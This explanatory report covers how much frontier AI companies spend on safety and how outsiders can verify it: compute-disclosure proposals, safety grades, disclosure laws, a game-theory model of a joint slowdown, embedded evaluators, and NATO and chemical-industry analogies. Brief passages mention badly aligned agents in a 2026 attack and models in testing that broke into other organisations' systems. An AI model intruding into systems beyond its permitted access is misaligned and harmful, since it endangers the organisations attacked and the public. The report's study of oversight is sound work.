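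Nearly a third of the pages in the public filing of 26 October cover risks, including the possibility that new models will arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* does not mention safety spending, though it includes details as minor as the company's mailing address. That suggests the public version didn't add a safety budget, but a list of striking numbers could easily have left out a dull one.

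Anthropic had little to gain from publishing a figure for its safety spending. Investors might see a high figure as a drag on growth, and safety advocates might see a low one as neglect. American accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that serves safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, as one would expect from a document written for investors. The September post was for a public already worried about the speed of AI development.

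Anthropic's shareholders would have limited power over its safety budget even if they could see it. The company's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A shareholder who thought safety spending was too low could complain or sell, but couldn't outvote the founders.

### A disclosure that others could check

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes more detailed disclosure. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, but it would also reveal more about safety than anything a developer has published.

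Each company would log all its computing jobs, with the number of chip-hours, the person or account responsible, and the code or data involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, then sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human reviewers. Every two weeks or so it would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen give an invented example:

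| Use of compute | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | Answering requests through apps and other software |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | Requests and answers that help train later models |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Checking for misuse |
| Capability research | 64% | Training, experiments, preparing data, and internal use of models for these |
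| Other research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use |

In the example, the other research is about 6 percent of all research compute. Anthropic's figure is the same, but it measures something different. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also makes models safer. If two-thirds of Anthropic's safety compute went to work that also made Claude more useful, Anthropic would report 2 percent under their rule rather than 6.

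Their rule is probably too strict for measuring safety spending, since it would exclude a lot of useful alignment research, but it does make relabelling much harder.

As another check on labels, the proposal would have each disclosure describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company had classed as having minimal effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute used by projects with this label actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. The check would work only if the company described its projects honestly and readers knew enough to spot a mislabelled one.

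Safety compute is harder to verify than capability compute because there is less of it. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its compute, the error would be larger than the 4 percent used for safety research in the example. An auditor could be confident that capability research had fallen from 64 to 20 percent, but not that safety research had risen from 4 to 6 percent.

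Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements are punishable, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports. They admit that executives could still lie, or that staff could mislead them. But a chief executive who is legally responsible for a figure has good reason to check it.

### Counting papers and people

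Most developers publish no compute figures, so outsiders count other things, and research papers are the easiest to count. Georgetown researchers reported in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000 papers. Their count covers universities and companies worldwide and uses a broad definition of safety, so it is weak evidence of any one developer's budget.

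*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) made a narrower count that covered only developers. It found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It also sorted the papers by approach, which shows which kinds of research the companies publish and which they leave to others.

Counting papers gives a short theoretical paper the same weight as a year-long experiment on a frontier model. It also misses unpublished work. A developer that moved its best safety researchers from writing papers to securing its own systems could spend more on safety and publish less. Companies also withhold capability research. A company that wants to look responsible can publish its safety work freely and keep its commercially valuable methods private, so safety's share of published papers might rise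 even while its share of research falls.

Staff counts are a closer proxy for spending, because salaries are a large part of the cost of safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Such estimates are least reliable for the largest companies, where outsiders have to guess who works on safety.

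Former employees can give better estimates for their own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and about 16 remained, because some had left the company and others had moved to different work. He had inside knowledge, but this was one person's count, and he had resigned over the company's approach to safety. His count excluded OpenAI staff working on the safety of current products.

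Job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees, about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people it had in September, to alignment, security and related work. An engineer who moves from building products to monitoring models may keep the same title, so anyone counting titles on a networking site could miss the whole transfer. They could also count too many people, since a "trust and safety" manager might spend most of the week dealing with spam.

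A careful outsider would check whether these measures agree. If a company's safety papers, staff and compute all fell in the same year, its safety effort probably changed. A fall in only one may just mean that people moved teams or stopped publishing.

### Grades for companies

The AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do and publish, rather than on their safety budgets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released the first edition in December 2024. The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of independent AI experts then gives each company a letter grade in several areas, and the institute averages these into an overall grade.

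The December 2025 edition rated eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The indicators include technical safety research and support for outside researchers, but a company can score on both without publishing what it spends.

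Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies got a D or lower, and none of the eight got higher than a D for existential safety.

An average can hide a weakness in the area that matters most for safety research. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D 1 point, a company with a B− in five areas and a D in existential safety would average about 2.4 points, or a C+. A company could get that grade with good policies on current products and very little research on controlling more capable systems.

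OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in the first edition to C+ a year later, and Google DeepMind's rose from D+ to C. The institute revised its indicators between those editions, which may explain some of the improvement. Better disclosure may also explain some of it. OpenAI did not publish a safety budget at either date, and its higher grade is not evidence that the budget grew.

The companies have mostly answered in general terms. Google DeepMind said in response to the July 2025 edition that its approach to safety went well beyond what the index captured. That is a fair objection to any grade based on public evidence, though the company could partly address it by publishing more. In December 2025 the company promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. xAI answered Reuters with "Legacy media lies", which appeared to be an automated reply.

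The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it isn't a neutral observer, and a company that disagrees with that position may distrust its grades. The outside panel reduces this problem, but the institute still chooses the panel and the indicators.

Grading works best on written promises. Anyone can check the institute's 2026 finding about weakened pause commitments by comparing the old and new policies. But if one of the companies had quietly halved its alignment team's compute, the reviewers might have had no way to know.

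### Whether a grade ever changed a budget

There seems to be no public evidence that a grade has raised or lowered any developer's safety budget. Researchers would need at least spending figures from before and after a grade to find such evidence, and they rarely have either.

Anthropic's decision to move staff in November 2026 shows how hard it would be to isolate a grade's effect. The company was already under pressure from several sources, so a bad grade the week before would have been one of many reasons for the move.

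A company can also improve its grade without spending much. Suppose a developer with a D could raise its grade either by publishing policies it already follows, which would take some lawyers' time, or by funding a new research programme for $50 million a year. If it cares only about the grade, it will publish the policies. The disclosure may still be worth having, but it adds little to safety spending.

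Grades would be more likely to affect budgets if outsiders made money depend on them. An insurer could charge a badly graded developer more, or a government department could refuse to buy its models. A developer that stood to lose a $300 million contract over a D would have a good reason to spend $50 million if that would improve the grade. The grade would then need to depend on safety work rather than on how well a company presents it. A common unit of reporting would also help, just as American factories all report their toxic releases in pounds.

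### What the law requires companies to publish

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish safety information or give it to regulators, but none requires them to report how much they spend on safety.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the broadest disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes.

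The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. This is why Dean and Larsen see the framework as a starting point for compute figures. A developer that chose to include the share of its compute used for safety would take some legal risk if it made the number up. The risk is small, though, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

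New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but will give developers only 72 hours to report serious incidents. It lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer could cut its alignment research every year and still comply with both laws, as long as it followed its published framework and described its risks accurately.

The European Union comes closest to asking about resources. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. The code does not quantify "appropriate", and signatories don't have to publish the amounts. European regulators can impose larger fines than the American states, up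 to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $140 million based on its 2025 revenue.

Most governments ask for less than these three do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. A rule on spending figures would go further, and it would need a definition of safety work that companies can't stretch to cover other work.

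The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used to train each model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Regulators could ask for safety compute in the same way. Safety compute is harder to define, however, because it depends on what each run was for, while an engineer can calculate training compute by adding up the operations in a training run.

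## Proposals to slow development together, and the problem of hidden progress

Outsiders usually have to guess what a developer spends on safety. Its rivals have similar trouble finding out how capable its unreleased models are. This makes it hard for developers to slow down together, because a company that holds back as agreed can't tell whether the others are secretly breaking the agreement.

### The proposals of 2026

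By September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers had signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to a count cited by Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them, and both companies endorsed the letter, SmarterX reported. In the passages that Fortune (2026) quotes, the signatories asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

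Critics complained that the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself, and The AI Daily Brief thought the objection had some merit. An Axios headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), suggests why the labs might not stop on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating.

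On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down. Models had begun to help build their successors, and he thought agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he argued, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

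1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

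Anthropic's prospectus came out six weeks later. As Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads it, the company refused to slow down alone but promised to host evaluators. Its six-week delay in November was a small exception to that refusal.

When Amodei (2026) announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed voluntary efforts such as the White House accord but warned that one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Some safety experts thought even his law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants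 to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Hosting evaluators might make a joint slowdown easier, depending on why the companies are racing, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

### When two companies would slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is its starting level plus all its progress since. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

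There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

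If both companies race, they pull further ahead of the threshold and stay in danger. If both pace, they advance at speed g, which keeps them exactly at the threshold, and they never face a disaster. Whether they race or pace depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1−g)(α−β), which is the profit growth each company gives up when both switch from racing to pacing. Below it, both companies race because the danger is too small to justify the lost growth, and either company would break an agreement to pace.

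The upper cutoff is (1−g)α, the larger amount of growth that the leading company gives up by slowing to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each company would do whichever it expected the other to do.

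Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, and that the hazard is 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so the hazard falls between them. Measured against each company's profit at the start, racing forever is worth

1/(r − α + β + 0.9) = 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345,

while pacing forever is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Both companies would be 16 percent better off if both paced, but neither can get that gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give a similar example in which the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold but has the same overall effect as a constant hazard of 0.9. In it, a company with a small lead that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout.

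That loss is only about 1.5 percent. The example also differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice only if the rival races. Companies in this position mainly need good reason to believe the others will hold back too.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, if g rose from 0.5 to just above 0.55, the upper cutoff would fall below the hazard and permanent racing would stop being an equilibrium. Government funding for safety research might therefore make companies more willing to wait, as well as giving them better methods. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing company.

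An agreement can also come too late. If two equally capable companies are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they don't grow and the danger remains. In the constant-hazard example, the paper's formulas imply that both companies would prefer to keep racing if safety needed more than about 0.12 of the game's time units to catch up.

### How long a company can hide its progress

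In the model so far, each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a monitoring lag between a company's internal progress and when its rival can see it. They assume that a new capability stays secret, earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it after a fixed delay, L.

Suppose both companies pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the agreement. A cheater can race for a time L before anyone notices. By then it has a lead of (1−g)L, which its rival can never close because both are now going at full speed.

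With the numbers above, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first part is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. The larger divisor in the second part reflects the profit a company loses when its rival speeds up. If L is 0.3, cheating is worth about 0.382, less than the 0.4 from pacing, so both companies keep the agreement. If L is 1, cheating is worth 0.410 and the agreement fails. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, or L is about 0.61.

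The limit depends heavily on the hazard, as this table calculated from the same formulas shows.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The length of a time unit in this example depends on how quickly a company discounts future profits. With r at 3, a profit one unit from now is worth only 5 percent of the same profit today. For a company that discounts the future at 30 percent a year, one unit would be ten years, and a lag of 0.61 would be about six years. The other numbers would look odd on that scale, though, and nobody has estimated any of them for the AI industry. A regulator therefore can't use the example to decide how many months of secrecy are too many, but it does show that companies with less to fear from a disaster need to see each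 other's progress sooner.

Reacting to Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Withholding a dangerous model protects people from its misuse. But if companies keep developing models and release them later, the lag grows, and in Fudenberg and Koh's game a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

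### What the game leaves out

Above all, companies in the game can't buy safety progress, because the threshold moves at the same rate whatever they spend. The game therefore can't show whether a joint slowdown would raise safety spending.

The model suggests that companies that had agreed to pace would have a commercial reason to want faster safety research. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the safe speed would rise, which would raise the value of pacing from 0.4 to about 0.417. The value of racing would stay at 0.345, because racing companies with a constant hazard face the same danger however far behind safety is. Each company would still prefer the other to pay for the research, because both use the same threshold.

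The companies are also assumed to know exactly where the threshold is. Anthropic's trouble deciding whether its own models had crossed its thresholds suggests that real companies would disagree about where it lies. A company that believed it was pacing might appear to its rival to be racing, and the agreement could collapse even if neither had meant to cheat.

In the version with a lag, only deployed models are dangerous. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, however, were still in testing. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a cheater faces the danger sooner, so cheating is probably somewhat less attractive than the table implies. But the public would face a danger that nobody outside the company knew about.

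Fudenberg and Koh also count only the profits that a disaster would destroy. They note that pacing development would be easier for companies that cared about the public's losses.

The game has only two players, so it also leaves out competitors who never joined the agreement. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the Americans halved their speed while Chinese developers advanced at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last a year and a 12-month lead two years. Amodei therefore wants tighter export controls on chips along with pacing, to give American companies more time before anyone catches up.

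### Why developers keep progress secret

Much of the secrecy protects trade secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive. The same details can matter for judging how dangerous a model is, so developers and evaluators have had disputes over what to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

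Security is another reason. Some information about a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and every additional person with access gives thieves another target. The evaluator METR disclosed two incidents from 2026 in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Competition law discourages rival companies from sharing plans for their next models, because they could use the information to avoid competing. Felstead lists the exchange of commercially sensitive information among the antitrust risks of working together on safety.

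Some progress stays hidden because companies use models internally before releasing them. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That may be a sensible precaution, but rivals can't test a model that only Anthropic can use.

### What embedded evaluators could reveal

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information. They generally can't see model architecture either, because they may also work for other companies and Anthropic worries about leaks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

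Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified. METR already had some experience of working this way. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

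Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Evaluators on a middle tier will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Both companies choose their own evaluators.

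Six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners.

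Checking a pacing agreement would take less work than auditing the whole company, because the evaluators would mainly need to know whether Anthropic had trained or begun to use a model beyond the agreed limit. A large training run occupies so many chips that it would be hard to hide from people with an employee's access. Progress from better methods would be harder to spot, especially for evaluators who can't see a model's architecture.

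Evaluators also have to publish quickly for rivals to learn anything in time. If they report every three months and take another month to write each report, a company could race for up to four months before its rivals found out. Evaluators could cut most of that lag by issuing a short statement every two weeks that no internal model had passed the agreed limit, without revealing how any model works.

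Rivals need the same kind of access to one another. If only Anthropic hosts evaluators, OpenAI can see whether Anthropic is slowing development, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. Openness also carries some risk, because a company that learns it has fallen behind may hurry to catch up, as players did in the experiment on AI races.

Waiting periods would limit how much a company could gain before anyone noticed. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days in Anthropic's trial. If training took no time, a company that waits 14 days could use six new models in turn to build their successors within 90 days, while a company that waits 90 days could use only one. During Anthropic's trial, models that the company judges safe to use internally may still help with safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期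 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Safety researchers can therefore use the newest model two weeks before researchers improving the next generation can.

### What confidential reports to governments could reveal

A government can compare companies without revealing their secrets to each other. Suppose three companies tell a government agency every two weeks how their best internal models scored on a common set of tests, and the agency announces only whether anyone has passed an agreed limit. If one company passes it, the other two find out within about two weeks without seeing its scores.

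Amodei's proposed law would give an agency some of this information. The law would require a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, well before release. Authorities could then block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Companies might report selectively, so the agency would need its own testers, or evaluators already inside the companies, to check the figures. The American testing centre's $10 million budget would cover little of this work. A Chinese developer would also have little reason to believe an American agency's assurance that American companies were pacing their development. Reports to one government could support a domestic agreement, but an international one would need inspectors that both sides trusted.

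### What competition-law guidance could change

Legal guidance could clarify what companies may share and agree on, though it wouldn't directly reveal anyone's progress. American law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could automatically condemn a joint pause too.

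The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on certain models after one fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
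| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails | High, because they agree to limit what they develop and sell |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells the others to pause when a model fails | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A law orders the developers to pause | None for obeying the law |

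A pause is more likely to last if companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these is also evidence of an agreement that may be illegal. Safety concerns might not excuse the companies. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public.

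Federal authorities could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would judge by weighing benefits against harms, and on how companies may exchange test results or incident reports through an auditor. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. Guidance would not remove all the legal risk, because states can bring their own cases and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. A law requiring the pause would protect companies much better, although Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

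The evaluator pledges seem to avoid most of this trouble because neither company's promise depended on the other's. Amodei made his unconditionally, and Altman chose to match it. Amodei believes that good practices often spread from company to company this way. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits mention a practice mainly to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. Hosting six evaluators also costs far less than delaying a model, so competitors may agree to host evaluators but not to delay their models.

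### Whether a joint slowdown protects incumbents

A slowdown could help today's leading companies keep their position. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that established developers can afford large legal teams and would write the rules to keep others out. He also thought Amodei had paid too little attention to the officials who would have the power to stop a model. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to restrain China through "regulatory monopolies".

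Supporters can reply that the rules would mostly apply to the leaders. The California and New York laws, like the Illinois law, reserve many of their requirements for developers with large revenues, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races until it catches up, sometimes while the leader waits. That would help a smaller company reach the frontier, but once there it could no longer win by moving faster than everyone else.

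The game also partly counters the suspicion that companies want to pace because restraint is profitable. In the constant-hazard example, both companies gain 16 percent from pacing, all of it from avoiding a disaster. Without the danger, racing would be worth 0.5 and pacing still 0.4, so pacing would leave each company 20 percent worse off.

Development is free in the game, but real developers spend billions on it. If a joint slowdown cut Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal compute by a quarter, the company would save about $1.5 billion every six months at its early 2026 rate. It might welcome the agreement for that reason alone. A government that approved a slowdown could require companies to spend the savings on safety research. This would increase safety spending and give companies less incentive to slow down when there was no danger.

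## Non-binding targets in defence spending and chemical pollution

The first White House commitments date from July 2023, and nobody outside the companies knows what the signatories spent on safety before then. Records of NATO defence spending and of pollution by the American chemical industry go back further and have better figures. In both cases, behaviour changed while an unenforced programme was running, and researchers have had to work out how much of the change would have happened anyway.

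### NATO's 2 percent guideline

At a 2014 summit in Wales, NATO's leaders pledged to spend 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. NATO (2026) describes this as a response to Russia's annexation of Crimea and to instability in the Middle East. Defence ministers had agreed on the same guideline in 2006. Countries that miss the target face no penalty.

All members of the alliance use the same definition of defence spending, which covers a national government's payments specifically for its own armed forces, those of its allies, or the needs of the alliance as a whole. It includes military pensions and research, even if the research never produces equipment, but excludes civil defence. Police and similar forces count only to the extent that they have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. For an airfield with both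 civilian and military uses, a government may count the military part only if it can identify or estimate the cost. AI developers have no such rule for counting work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

NATO has published comparable defence spending figures for its members since 1963. They can differ considerably from the figures in national budgets because NATO uses its own definition.

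A single percentage can still mislead. A government could move towards 2 percent by raising military pensions, which would add nothing to its fighting strength. Partly for this reason, the 2014 pledge included a second target, that at least 20 percent of defence spending should go to major equipment and related research. The percentage also rises if GDP falls while spending stays the same. A country that spends $18 billion out of a GDP of $1,000 billion is at 1.8 percent, and it would reach 2 percent if its GDP fell to $900 billion.

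The table shows how many members met the guideline, according to Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?*

| Year | Members at 2 percent or more |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 23 of 32 |
| 2025 | All 32 (expected) |

Ahram Online's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year* (2026) confirms that every member has now passed the target of 2 percent of GDP. Nine members met it in 2020, some of them probably because the pandemic had shrunk their economies, and only six met it in 2021, seven years after the pledge. Most of the increase came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but nine countries still missed the 2024 deadline.

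Counting only the members that meet the target misses some of the early progress, since a country that goes from 1 to 1.8 percent of GDP still doesn't count. The combined spending of the European members and Canada rose from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025.

It is hard to separate the pledge's effect on spending from that of Russian aggression, because the annexation of Crimea prompted the pledge and every member made it, so no group of allies faced the same danger without one. Differences between the members help a little. PBS's *All NATO members projected to hit old spending target* reports that the highest spenders are eastern countries that Moscow once ruled, with Poland at a projected 4.5 percent, Lithuania at 4 percent and Latvia at 3.7 percent. Fear of Russia can explain why Poland spends more than twice the 2 percent that all the allies had pledged, while the pledge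 itself can't.

Spain and Belgium are a better test of the guideline because they are far from Russia and have serious economic problems. They also reached 2 percent, after President Trump had repeatedly demanded that allies spend more. The guideline may have mattered here by giving him a figure to demand and letting everyone see who was behind. He could also put pressure on the allies because they depend on American protection. The 2 percent target had achieved much less between 2006 and 2014, when there was no such pressure to meet it.

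In 2025 the allies replaced the target with 5 percent by 2035. At least 3.5 percent must meet the existing definition, a level only three countries had reached in 2025, and each country has to submit annual plans for reaching it. The remaining 1.5 percent can go to broader purposes, such as protecting infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and encouraging innovation. Governments will find this part easier to meet by relabelling existing spending.

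### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group for American chemical companies, started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies suffered for accidents at others.

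Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but let them decide how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, and AI developers face the same problem with a joint pause.

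In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They tracked 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only about 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

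King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility with others in its branch of the industry, such as a paint factory with other paint factories, by estimating how much a facility of its size would normally release and measuring how far it was above or below that level.

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their toxicity-weighted releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, and neither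 method found that membership helped.

Total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members could easily have credited Responsible Care with this industry-wide decline. Lenox later attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

The study has limits. Members may have reported their releases more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also left out chemical accidents, because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of how well a company manages risk. Responsible Care may have improved emergency planning or worker safety without affecting routine releases.

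King and Lenox's explanation is that the programme attracted companies that needed protection from scrutiny, because joining made a dirty company look clean and gave outsiders less reason to press it to improve. They suggest that Responsible Care may even have done more to improve non-members, by drawing attention to them.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, is a contrasting case. Research credits it with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also pass its findings to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and one of those times the commission carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

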